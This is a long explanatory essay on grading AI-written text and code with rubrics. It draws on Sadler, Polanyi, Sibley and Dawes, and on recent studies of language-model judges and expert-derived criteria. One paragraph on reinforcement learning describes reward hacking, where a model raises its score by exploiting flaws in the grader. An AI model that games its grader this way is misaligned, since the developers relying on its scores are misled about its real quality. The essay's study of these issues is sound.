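# Grading AI-generated writing and code with rubrics when part of the quality standard is tacit

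## What a rubric is, and what it means for a quality standard to be tacit

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with levels or pass conditions, that a grader applies to a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, oral presentations and science projects. In the last few years, AI researchers have also used them to grade the text and code that language models produce and, increasingly, to train the models. The word comes from the Latin for red. In ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), educational testing specialist James Popham writes that medieval monks opened each major section of a copied book with a large red letter, and that "rubric" came to mean a section heading. He says the people who scored students' compositions adopted the word for their scoring rules around the 1970s.

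A rubric stands in for a quality standard, which is what competent judges in a field require of good work, whether or not anyone has written it down. In writing and programming, those judges often recognise good work without being able to say in full what makes it good. The part of the standard that they apply in their judgements but have not fully stated is tacit. A rubric that contains only what they can say may miss some of what they value. It may also give credit for surface regularity, meaning easily detected features such as fluency, tidy structure and full coverage, which poor work can also have.

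### The parts of a rubric

Popham lists three parts of a rubric: the criteria, a description of better and worse work on each criterion, and a scoring strategy. A criterion is a single property the grader judges, such as coherence. The essay rubric below takes its four criteria from Popham's examples. Its pass conditions and weights are illustrative, as is the entire code rubric.

Task: a 500-word essay for or against closing a town's high street to cars.

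| Criterion | Pass condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The essay takes a position, and each paragraph advances it | 3 |
| Supporting detail | A specific fact or example backs each main claim | 3 |
| Word choice | The words are exact and suit a general reader | 2 |
| Mechanics | Spelling, grammar and punctuation are correct | 2 |

Task: a change to an online shop's code, so that a customer who clicks "pay" twice pays once.

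| Criterion | Pass condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A second click causes no second charge, and all tests pass | 4 |
| Scope | The change touches only what the fix needs | 2 |
| Fit with the existing codebase | The new code follows the project's usual patterns | 2 |
| Readability | A reviewer can follow the change without running it | 2 |

Some of these lines leave a grader little to decide. A machine can run the tests, and a spelling checker will find many of the errors the mechanics line covers. But to apply "exact words" or "the project's usual patterns", the grader must already know what such words and patterns look like.

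*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares the two main ways of grading a piece of work. In analytic grading, the grader judges each criterion separately and then combines the results by a rule. In holistic grading, the grader judges the work as a whole, gives it a grade, and finds the reasons afterwards. Both depend on a person's judgement, which analytic grading divides into smaller judgements. Cyril Burt proposed marking school compositions by separate criteria in 1920, and the early aim was to make scorers agree more. Universities mostly kept to holistic grading until the mid-1990s and have since moved steadily towards analytic grading. Sadler thinks the theory behind this move is weaker than its supporters suppose.

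### Polanyi on what people know and cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with physical skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a completely wrong theory of how she does it. Similarly, we recognise a friend at a glance, though any description we can give would fit millions of other people. Polanyi notes that the British police had witnesses assemble a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then used the picture only as one clue among others.

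Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. We attend to the whole (the face, the ride, the meaning of a sentence), and we rely on the details that make it up without attending to them. He calls the first focal awareness and the second subsidiary awareness. We cannot be aware of the same detail in both ways at once. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound, it stops seeming to mean anything. Like the cyclist, an editor reading a paragraph for its sense presumably relies on sentence length, word order and many other details without attending to them, and can report only that the paragraph drags.

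Polanyi thought that some of this knowledge could be made explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which helps in training, but the learner must still find the knack of combining them. Similarly, definitions of things in the world eventually depend on pointing at instances, and the learner has to work out what the instances share. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but the list is useless to them until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside. Similarly, even a well-chosen rubric criterion needs a grader who can recognise the property in the work. Polanyi later put the point in the form most people now quote, "we can know more than we can tell", in *The Tacit Dimension*.

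### Four reasons why a criterion may be missing

The word "tacit" is too coarse for someone building a rubric, because the remedy for a missing criterion depends on why it is missing. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates tacit knowledge into things we could describe if somebody made the effort, things our bodies can do, and knowledge that belongs to a community. The bodily kind matters little for grading essays or code, but the other two matter a lot. Graders also face cases that lie between those two, as well as plain disagreement.

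Often a criterion is tacit only because nobody has written it down. An editor may keep marking down essays whose last paragraph introduces a claim that the body never argued for, but never tell the writers about this criterion because it seems too obvious to mention. A senior programmer may reject every change that catches an error and silently discards it, although the team's written guide doesn't mention this. Either of them could write down the missing criterion in a minute once a colleague noticed the pattern. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls such knowledge relational and says it is tacit "for no deep reason". People leave it unsaid because they are keeping a secret or do not realise what the other person needs to hear. Such knowledge may be fairly common. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can learn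 from experts' responses and actions, then write out knowledge behind them in a form that helps novices. If that result holds up for writing and programming, some of what experts leave out of their rubrics could be written down.

Other criteria have a name that conveys little without examples, such as "restraint" in an obituary or "idiomatic" code, meaning code written as fluent users of the programming language would write it. A newcomer will learn more about restraint from three obituaries that have it and three that lack it than from any definition. Sadler says such terms become usable through a mixture of example, definition and contrast with neighbouring criteria. He also warns that different teachers interpret the same word differently, and that one teacher may interpret it differently from one assignment to the next. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026)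 connects this to the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between thin rules, which can be specified completely, like a recipe, and thick rules, which take an apprenticeship to interpret. A rubric can include a thick criterion, but its author should attach samples of graded work.

Some properties may be impossible for anyone to state, with or without examples. Readers may agree that the ending of a story feels earned, yet for every rule an editor proposes (plant the clue early, let the character choose), some stories obey the rule and their endings still feel unearned. Experienced engineers may likewise recognise that a program's division into modules suits the changes it is likely to need, while the maxims they offer in support contradict one another. Sadler accepts that some such characteristics may be impossible to articulate even in principle. Collins holds only that nobody can now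 foresee a way to explain community knowledge, and he leaves open that a future discovery could change this. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished product is acceptable. He also points out that all kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to the person trying to acquire them, so an expert who says "I just know" has not shown that the criterion is impossible to state.

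Sometimes experts can state their criteria but disagree about them. One editor wants the thesis in the first paragraph, while another prefers an essay that builds up to it. One code reviewer wants repeated code merged into a shared function at once, while another would wait until the third use. More interviews will not uncover a single standard, because the experts hold different ones, so whoever writes the rubric has to choose one standard or write two rubrics. How widely academics share their standards is also unsettled. Bloxham, in *You can see the quality in front of your eyes*, lists whether consensus is broad or local among the questions that theory has not adequately explained. Even an agreed grade does not rule out disagreement, since Sadler observes that assessors often give a work the same overall mark while differing substantially on the separate criteria.

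### The language-model judge

A language-model judge is a language model that someone prompts to grade or compare outputs, with or without a rubric. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, keeps the two ideas apart: the rubric is the evaluation standard, and the judge is the evaluator. The usual pipeline starts with a task and an output, say the high-street essay. The judge receives both, together with the criteria, and gives the output a score between 0 and 1 on each criterion. A combination rule then turns those scores into one number. The survey's standard rule is a weighted average. If the rubric has k criteria, with weights w₁ to wₖ and scores c₁ to cₖ, the overall score is

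S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Suppose an essay fully meets the line on organisation, half meets the one on supporting detail, fully meets the one on word choice, and fails the one on mechanics. Its score is (3×1 + 3×0.5 + 2×1 + 2×0) / 10, or 0.65.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that runs this pipeline. The program calls the judge separately for each criterion, so that its impression of one is less likely to affect its verdict on another. A criterion can be a yes-or-no condition, a scale of ordered levels or a set of unordered categories. The judge may answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and must attach a short explanation to every verdict. Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score is cheaper, but it doesn't show what each criterion contributed.

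Rao and Callison-Burch tried the software on university chemistry answers that people had already graded against 27 yes-or-no criteria. On 819 decisions, the judge (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) matched the human verdict 78.0% of the time from the criteria alone, and 80.7% of the time when it also saw five graded examples. The gain was small, with 54 decisions improving and 32 getting worse. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on the human grades reached 86.8%. A plausible explanation is that, even in chemistry, the graders' decisions reflected part of their standard that the written criteria left out, though training on the task could have helped in other ways.

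### Why rubrics spread in 2025 and 2026

A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but much of what developers now want from models, such as a research report or a reply to a worried patient, has no answer key because many different answers would be good. Rubrics offer a way to score such work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from using rubrics for evaluation, up to 2023, to using them as a training signal in 2025 and 2026. For HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, nearly ten for each. Few projects can pay for that, so many developers now have language models draft the criteria.

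Rubrics are also attractive because people can inspect the list of reasons behind a score. The older alternative, a reward model, is a neural network that learns from human preferences and outputs only a score, while its standard of quality stays hidden in its parameters. A researcher who doubts a rubric score can look up which criterion the output failed and reword that criterion or change its weight. But Rao and Callison-Burch caution that a judge's explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review. The researcher can therefore read the criteria and the verdicts, but can't reliably tell what produced the verdicts.

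The format also favours criteria that are easy to verify. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as explicit, structured, divisible into independent units, and verifiable. In its finest-grained form, which they call atomic, every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. They note that this form arises naturally where a grader can check facts or instructions one by one. "The report names its sources" fits this form more easily than "the ending feels earned", so a rubric author who wants clear verdicts has a reason to leave the second criterion out.

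### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same result. Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A rubric can be highly reliable but have poor validity. For example, if a rubric gives an essay a point each for an introduction, three headings, two citations and a conclusion, any two graders will reach the same total every time, but an essay with a worthless argument can score full marks. Popham found a milder version of this problem in published school tests. One task showed a cross-section of a vacuum bottle, and every criterion concerned the features of that picture. Such criteria make scoring quick and scorers more likely to agree, but they do not capture the general skill the task is meant to test.

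The same problem can arise with language-model judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes first checking whether a judge stays consistent when the wording of its prompt changes, and comparing it with people only if it passes. One of its measures is the share of variation in the judge's quality estimates that reflects differences between the works rather than measurement error. By convention, 0.7 or more is acceptable. Checking consistency first is sensible, but this check involves no human judgements, so a judge that consistently preferred longer answers could presumably pass it.

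Judges tend to agree more on some criteria than on others. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges from different companies grade AI-written research reports, the judges disagreed on 21.5% of the criteria overall. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that involved critical analysis, but on 14 to 15% of those about enumeration and depth. Dropping the most disputed criteria would raise agreement, but it would also remove much of what a reader wants from a research report.

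Comparing a judge's grades with human labels, the obvious test of validity, can also mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that graders blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. It also argues that neither reliability nor validity, as it defines them, limits the other. Sadler takes the more traditional view that unreliable grades weaken any conclusion drawn from them, but on either view consistent grades may still be invalid.

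The difference matters more once the score feeds into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a grader scores each one, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes from a rubric, training pushes the model towards whatever the judge credits under those criteria, whether or not a competent reader would value it. A grading flaw that would have distorted a few scores in an evaluation can then change how the model usually responds. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting such flaws instead of doing better work.

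## Deciding whether the standard can be written down

Before choosing criteria, a rubric writer has to decide whether a list of criteria should settle the grade at all. Sadler argues in detail that it often shouldn't. He writes about university work such as essays, project reports and designs, where very different answers can be equally good, and he objects to criteria that a teacher fixes before seeing the answers. Rubrics for language models usually have preset criteria too. Defenders of lists can point to the poor record of unaided judgement and to decades of studies in which simple formulas did better than experts.

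### What markers do with a list

Sadler starts from six observations of university markers. Those who are supposed to grade analytically rarely read a work once for each criterion. They form a view of the whole while noting strengths and faults, and afterwards fill in a level for each criterion. Sadler cites a 1963 book on school compositions, which describes beginners choosing the total from a general impression and then distributing the points to match it.

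A marker's overall judgment of an essay and the grade from the formula sometimes differ. A marker may think an essay "brilliant" even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, which the formula requires for the top grade. Another essay may do well on every criterion and still seem mediocre to the marker. Some markers accept the formula's grade and ignore their impression. Others adjust the levels until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves. Sadler says they feel uneasy about this and seldom mention it to students or colleagues.

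Sometimes the teacher knows what the rubric has missed. Suppose a student writing about closing the high street finds an error in the council's traffic figures, but the rubric has no criterion for original evidence. The teacher implicitly promised to use only the listed criteria when she published them. She can't openly credit the discovery, and if she spreads the credit over the listed criteria, she misreports her reasons. Sadler finds this ironic, because people adopt rubrics partly to make the reasons for grades visible.

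He also noticed problems with the criteria themselves. Criteria that look distinct on paper can overlap once marking begins, so a marker who has scored organisation and support may have nothing left to assess under "coherence". Teachers use different lists for the same kind of work, and few ask whether the lists are equally valid. Markers can also agree on a grade while disagreeing about the criteria behind it, so students cannot rely on the separate scores to learn what to improve.

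Sadler refined these observations in conversations with academics, some of whom recognised a problem only after he described it or when they next met it in their own marking. He gives no figures for how often each problem occurs. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) provide some direct evidence in *Mark my words*. They recorded 12 lecturers at two English universities thinking aloud while each marked two pieces of written work. In almost every case the lecturer reached an overall verdict, usually by placing the work in a grade band and then settling on an exact mark. Nobody added up marks for separate elements. Seven of the 12 mentioned criteria as they marked, but lecturers mostly used the written criteria late, to check, refine or defend a grade. Only one read them through before starting.

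When lecturers did consult the criteria partway through an essay, they tended to check whether an element was present without judging its quality. Two-thirds of them also compared the essay with other students' work, and one changed his marks to widen the gap between a better essay and a worse one. They often commented on missing apostrophes and badly formatted references, but these faults seldom seemed to determine the grade.

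The study supports Sadler's account of how markers reach their grades, but it cannot show that the grades are right. It is also small, the lecturers were volunteers, and giving each of them two pieces may have encouraged comparison. Bloxham and colleagues also mention an experiment in which thinking aloud made people concentrate on surface characteristics.

Markers who adjust the levels are correcting the list without saying so. Software that calls a language-model judge separately for each criterion, as Rao and Callison-Burch's does, makes no such correction, so the brilliant essay gets the formula's grade. A rubric that worked well for teachers may therefore work worse in automated grading, because some of its success came from the teachers' corrections.

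### Why a longer list may not help

A list of criteria that is short enough to manage can cover only some of what might matter, so adding missing criteria won't make it complete. Sadler notes that published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, whereas one collection drawn from such lists had over 50 and could have been longer. If a teacher applies the same short list to every essay, some essays will probably have important features that it doesn't cover.

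Using all 50 criteria would create other problems. Most criteria consist of words with fuzzy boundaries, so one criterion may include another or make it redundant. People also write criteria before they see the work, but part of a criterion's meaning only becomes clear when someone applies it. And the more finely a rubric divides quality, the harder it is to combine the parts into a grade, since the grade depends partly on how they relate. Sadler has separate objections to simply adding up the scores.

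A longer list also can't include properties that nobody has yet put into words. Sadler says that finding the words is slow in young fields, where people are still inventing new kinds of work, and that they may have to use a metaphor in the meantime.

Sadler calls this problem indeterminacy, in the technical sense that a system for solving a class of problems is indeterminate if it cannot produce complete solutions from its own resources. Here the problem is to find the right grade, the system is the preset criteria and the rule for combining them, and the inputs are the marker's judgements. If a criterion is vague, the teacher can define it better, and if the marker is unsure, she can read the essay again. Neither helps when the essay's main strength is not among the preset criteria. The system still produces a grade that looks like any other. To do better, the teacher would have to change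 the system, for instance by letting markers add criteria as they read.

However, Sadler exempts one kind of work, where the criteria cover everything that quality means. His example is a task where students devise a strategy for solving a class of technical problems. The teacher judges whether the strategy works, how much time and other overhead it needs, and how well it handles difficult cases. She can measure all of these, and if nothing else matters, they are the whole quality standard. A script that somebody will run once and delete may be this kind of work, but the same script probably isn't if other people must maintain it, because they will also have to read it.

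### Terms that need taste

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley gives a reason to expect that some criteria will never reduce to simple checks. He separates two kinds of remark about a work. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can report that a novel has many characters and deals with life in a manufacturing town, but it takes taste to see that the characters never come to life. By taste he means an ability to notice things rather than a personal liking. He calls a term aesthetic if people need taste to apply it, such as "unified", "delicate", "moving" or "trite".

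These qualities depend on features that anyone can see, and a good critic can point to the pale colours and curving lines that make a picture delicate. But Sibley argues that no set of such features guarantees that the term applies. A shape with four equal sides and four right angles must be square. Nobody could list everything that counts towards being intelligent, but being good at chess can count only in favour, and nobody can deny that a person with enough abilities of this sort is intelligent. "Delicate" doesn't work even in this looser way. A vase may be pale, slender and gently curved, yet insipid rather than delicate. Regular metre and rhyme can strengthen one poem and make another monotonous. A richer vocabulary for describing features would not help, because the exact shade that works in one picture can spoil another.

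However, observable features can rule a term out. A painting that consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground cannot be garish. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later philosophical paper, criticises the way Sibley describes such exclusions, but it also holds that dull objects cannot be garish and that no descriptive properties suffice for an aesthetic term. This suggests that simple rubric checks are safer for rejecting work than for certifying that it is good.

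Sibley imagines a man who lacks taste and hides it by working out rules for what other people call delicate. He will often be right, but a slight change in the object could make his rules fail. A grader who scores "vivid prose" by counting concrete nouns and active verbs is in the same position. Counting may be good enough if the essays are all of a familiar kind, since Sibley's argument implies only that the counts can't guarantee vividness, and they could still correlate with it usefully. The argument also allows a rubric to include the word "vivid" if the grader can recognise vividness. Sibley sets aside the question of how qualities like delicacy make a whole work good. His argument therefore counts against turning every criterion into a yes-or-no check on observable features, but not against lists as such.

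### The case for writing criteria down

Sadler himself explains why teachers adopted lists. Students who know the criteria in advance can aim to meet them. It seems fairer to judge a student against fixed criteria than to rank her against classmates she did not choose. Lists also apply the same template to everyone, show students how they were graded, and make feedback quicker to give. Fairness to the author hardly matters when a language model wrote the essay, but a developer comparing two models still needs the same template for both, and a team trying to improve a model needs to know which criteria its essays fail.

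Researchers have been documenting the faults of holistic marking since the 1920s. In the order effect, a mediocre essay gets a lower grade after several excellent essays and a higher grade after several poor ones. In the halo effect, a marker's knowledge of a student's personality or diligence influences the grade. Markers may also be biased by race, ethnicity or gender, and they can drift towards leniency or severity as they work through a large pile. Sadler replies that lists of criteria do not remove these faults, because the marker still has to judge each criterion, and there is no reason to expect errors on different criteria to cancel out. Order effects and drift are also a weaker argument against holistic marking when a language model is the judge and receives each essay in a fresh prompt, because it has no previous essay to compare with.

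*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) reviews research comparing holistic and analytic marking and finds that studies contradict one another on which method makes markers agree more. It also reports that overall marks hide differences in how markers use the criteria, and that the claim that holistic marking is more valid remains unsubstantiated. Its own data come from a British university department where markers gave 3,436 exam essays an overall mark and a level on each criterion. Staff had said how much weight they expected each criterion to carry, but when the researchers estimated the weights from the marks, the most important criteria came out in a different order. Markers may therefore not know how they use their own criteria. This is a problem for anyone who builds a rubric from the weights that experts state, but also a reason to be wary of overall marks that nobody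 has analysed.

Some teachers combine the methods. In *Problems with grading rubrics for complex assignments*, Hendricks describes marking philosophy essays by forming an overall impression and then checking it against a rubric to catch anything overlooked. Hendricks tells students in the rubric that it does not cover everything, so giving credit for a strength it doesn't list breaks no promise to them. This seems consistent with Sadler's view, in a companion chapter that Hendricks quotes, that grading only by global judgement, without any criteria, is as inappropriate as compiling every grade by set rules.

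### Formulas that do better than experts

A stronger argument for lists comes from psychology. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas using numerical information, and the formulas did better. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even crude formulas can beat experts. A linear model is a weighted sum of the available information, much like the weighted average that scores a rubric. A proper linear model uses the weights that best predict some known outcome, while an improper one uses weights set another way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal.

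Dawes's main example comes from the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where staff rated 111 of their graduate students. He tried to predict the ratings from three things the department knew at admission: a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was. Weighting the three equally gave a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Weights fitted to the data gave 0.38 when he tested them on students outside the fitting sample. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, but he could use just 23 students for that comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

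According to Dawes, experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. If the same is true of marking essays, a marker should score each criterion and use a formula to combine the scores into a grade, which is the method Sadler criticises.

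A formula can even be more accurate than the expert it imitates. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a separate formula for each of 29 clinicians, modelling how that clinician used a personality questionnaire to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. In 26 cases the formula was more accurate than the clinician. Dawes thinks this happens because the formula applies the expert's underlying policy more consistently than the expert does.

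Sadler replies that grading differs from these cases. A judgement that an essay is coherent is not a measurement like a test score, and teachers have no accepted principle for choosing criteria or weights. Above all, grading has no independent outcome. Researchers could check the doctors' ratings against survival, but they can check an essay's grade only against other people's judgements, even if they average several judges to get a steadier standard than one judge would give.

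Sadler is right that the results do not carry over automatically. But his reply does not show that markers combine their impressions any better than the doctors did, and without an independent outcome to check against, nobody can show that holistic grades are more accurate. Dawes is reluctant to rely on unaided intuition even when nobody can measure the outcome. He suggests that a simple formula may still help if people know which variables matter and whether each one counts for or against.

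Linear models work well when a higher score on each variable goes with a better result, whatever the values of the other variables. Dawes and Sibley can be reconciled through this condition. Regular metre doesn't meet it, because regular metre helps some poems and harms others. "The metre suits the poem" does meet it, but only a reader with taste can score that criterion. A formula is therefore more promising when it combines experts' scores on criteria like this one than when it combines simple counts.

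### Fixing the content early or late

Lawmakers face a similar choice. They can set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, or they can require drivers to go at a reasonable speed and let courts decide what was reasonable. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard, a narrower use of the word than in "quality standard". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a legal standard requires afterwards, when it judges what somebody did.

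Kaplow (2012) also stresses in *General Characteristics of Rules* that the amount of detail is a separate matter. A rule can be simple or complex, and so can the reasoning a court applies later. Rubric authors can easily confuse the two. Expanding "uses sources well" into a paragraph about appropriate, relevant and thoughtful use adds detail, but the grader still has to decide what counts as appropriate.

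Setting a rule in advance means working out what is right once, rather than again in each case. Rules are therefore more worthwhile when the same kind of case comes up often. A developer who will grade 100,000 medical replies, for example, has good reason to decide at the start which dosages are safe. Rules set in advance also let people know what is expected of them before they act, which is the openness that teachers want from a published list.

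A written rule will misjudge some cases. If every paragraph of a report must cite a source, a paragraph of the writer's own careful reasoning will fail and one with an irrelevant citation will pass. A grader who judges each report after reading it can deal with both, and can also credit a student who found an error in a council's figures, but she may decide differently next week. Courts limit this inconsistency by following earlier decisions, and graders could do something similar by keeping a file of hard cases, with the verdict and the reason for each.

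### Sorting a standard into its parts

Most quality standards mix properties that suit a rule with others that need judgement, so an author can decide property by property:

1. Ask experts to grade several works and explain their grades. List every property they mention.
2. Try each property as a rule. Ask whether an outsider could check it, and ask the experts for an excellent work that breaks it. If an outsider can check it and the experts can't think of such a work, make it a rule.
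3. Try the remaining properties as guided judgements. Describe each one briefly, attach examples that have it and examples that lack it, and ask two competent people to apply it to new works. If they mostly agree, give future graders the same description and examples. If they disagree because they want different things, settle on one standard first.
4. Leave whatever remains to unguided judgement. A competent reader gives an overall verdict and then writes down the reasons. If the same reason keeps coming up, take it back to step 2.

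Consider a newspaper feature about a town that is losing its last bank branch, and the design of an API for storing photographs. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program uses another. The sorting might come out like this:

| | Newspaper feature | API design |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Quotations match the recordings; the reporter asked the bank for a reply | Programs that use the old version still run; every command has documentation |
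| Guided judgement | The opening gives readers a reason to go on; the scenes support the argument | Names tell programmers what the commands do; the commands are hard to misuse |
| Unguided judgement | The people in the piece come to life | The design suits the way programmers think about the task |

An editor who wants a feature's opening to make people read on needs guided judgement to assess it. She might first propose a rule that features open with a person and never with a statistic. An outsider could check this in seconds, but the rule would exclude a superb feature she remembers that opened with a number. Whether the people in the piece come to life is harder to teach through examples, because what works in one feature may seem forced in the next.

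For the API, a programmer might propose that no command should take more than four inputs, then recall an excellent drawing library that breaks this limit. His real worry is that people will mix the inputs up, which belongs under guided judgement, with examples of confusing commands. Experienced reviewers would have to judge whether the whole design suits the task, but the author can also get some of the independent evidence that Sadler finds missing from grading. She can give the API to a few programmers who have never seen it, ask them to write a small program with it, and count their mistakes. The feature article has no equally good test, since its readership also depends on the headline and the day's other news.

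The sorting also helps settle whether a list should produce the grade. The rules, the guided judgements and the trial with programmers might together cover most of what reviewers care about in the API, so a total score would be reasonable there. For the feature, graders can use the list to reject a piece with invented quotations or to show a writer that her opening is weak. But much of the difference between a competent feature and a very good one depends on what is in the last row of the table, so an editor should still decide the grade.

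## Drawing criteria out of expert work and expert judgement

The sorting procedure above starts from experts' explanations of their grades, which leave a lot out. Experts also show what they value when they mark passages that bother them, rewrite those passages or choose between two good answers. Their published work shows it too. Researchers have drawn criteria from all of these, but the criteria from each source leave out something different.

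### Marking the faults in a passage

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. People use it confidently but don't agree on what it means. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define the word and list the features that make a text slop. The researchers then grouped the answers until no new categories appeared. Relevance came up in nine answers, and factual accuracy and repetition in seven each, while only one person mentioned needlessly complex words. The final list has seven categories: density (how much a text conveys for its length), relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone.

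Five professional copy-editors tried the list on news articles and on short answers to search queries. They first said whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled each one with a category. When they met to compare results, they disagreed mostly about terms and labelling strategy, and less about which passages were faulty. For example, they had to settle whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar.

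Three of the editors then annotated the rest of the texts. For each pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of the highlighted passages in the articles overlapped. But they agreed on whether a text was slop overall only about as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa comes out lower when a label is uncommon, but a second measure that allows for this ranged only from 0.07 to 0.21.

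The overlap figure isn't corrected for chance, and editors who highlight freely will sometimes mark the same passage by luck, so the contrast is probably smaller than it looks. It still suggests that a rubric author should collect marked passages as well as overall verdicts. Two editors may object to the same paragraph even though only one calls the article slop. They presumably see the same fault but weight it differently.

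Agreement also varied between the categories. On the second measure it was 0.75 for factuality and 0.73 for bias, but 0.24 for relevance and tone and only 0.15 for structure. The low figure for structure is surprising because structure includes repetition, which a program can count. Perhaps the editors noticed the same repeated phrases but disagreed about when repetition becomes a fault. If so, the criterion "avoids repetition" needs graded examples, even though it sounds simple to check.

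This method collects only faults that can be located in a specific passage. An editor can highlight a cliché, but she has no passage to highlight when an essay never considers the other side. A text with no marked passages may still be dull. Criteria from this source are therefore better for catching bad work than for recognising very good work.

### Rewriting the passage

An editor who rewrites a sentence shows which version she prefers, even if she can't say why. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had professional writers edit paragraphs generated by language models. Writers then ranked different versions of a paragraph and put the professionally edited one first 65% of the time. Their agreement was moderate (0.505).

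The researchers also had a model do the rewriting. Its versions ranked about equally whether professional writers or software had picked out the passages to fix. This suggests that the model's main difficulty was writing good replacements, not finding the faults. A list of faults may therefore be more useful for grading a paragraph than for improving it.

A rubric author can sort a collection of edits into named faults, such as clichés, redundancy and needless explanation, and turn each fault into a criterion, or she can use the edits to train a model to predict which version an expert would prefer. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) did the latter in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, using 1,282 pairs of paragraphs from the earlier project. Each pair contained an AI draft and its edited version, both scored for quality from 1 to 10. Experts had made about eight edits per paragraph.

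The best of the resulting reward models picked the better text 74% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements. GPT-4o scored 41% without examples and 54% with five, and the reasoning model o3 scored 64%. But the reward model's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect on one set that mostly required telling human from AI text, to 67% on pairs where people had written both texts, to 51% on ordinary users' votes between two AI answers. A commercial AI detector, which wasn't built to judge quality, scored 65% overall, so much of the reward model's 74% may come from telling human from AI text.

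The researchers' test with nine experienced writers is more informative because every text came from a model. They started with 100 AI drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, generated 20 edited versions of each, and had the reward model pick the best. The writers ranked this pick against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The pick's average rank was 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when its scores for two texts differed by more than one point. When the scores were within half a point, an individual writer agreed with it only about 55% of the time. The model can therefore help an editor reject a clearly weaker draft, but it is little better than chance at choosing between two close ones.

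The edits came without reasons, so the researchers collected a few explanations from two professional writers and had a language model write the rest in the same style. The best model on the benchmark didn't use these explanations. A rubric author who relied on them would mostly be working from a model's guesses about why the editor changed each sentence.

Edits also start from a model's draft, so they show how to repair a mediocre paragraph, which may be very different from what a good novelist would have written. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model hasn't fully learned to reward better human writing. They later added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, and simply assigned them scores of 10 and 7.5, respectively. The retrained model scored other passages by award-winning authors above the output of every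 language model tested, but the researchers' choice of scores had pushed it in that direction.

### Writing the checklist with experts

The most direct method is for experts to write the criteria themselves. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) has 11 tasks from nine fields, including law, medicine, chemistry and finance, each with a checklist that experts designed or validated. The checklist for summarising a legal case has 26 items, such as the cause of action, the legal basis of the claim and the remedy the plaintiff wants. Experts spent more than 10 hours on that checklist.

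Each task also comes with reference answers written by people. A language model extracts what the graded output and the reference each contain on every item, and a second model compares the two item by item. The models that Ruan and colleagues tested, all from early 2025 or before, produced something relevant for more than 67% of the items, but the best of them averaged only 26.8 out of 100 when the content had to match the reference. For summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, outputs that covered more items tended to score lower.

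A criterion such as "states the remedy the plaintiff seeks" is risky without a reference answer, because a summary that states the wrong remedy can still pass. Experts may not think to add "correctly", since a colleague reading the summary would check that anyway.

The researchers chose only tasks for which they could write a well-defined rubric, so their checklists show how detailed a written standard can be in favourable cases, but not how common such cases are.

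When a rubric already exists, as on many university courses, its author can compare it with the criteria that markers use privately. She could ask each marker to grade a few essays without looking at the rubric and write down what raised or lowered each grade, then look for reasons that are missing from the rubric. Markers who had just read the rubric would probably borrow its words.

### Splitting criteria and comparing strong answers

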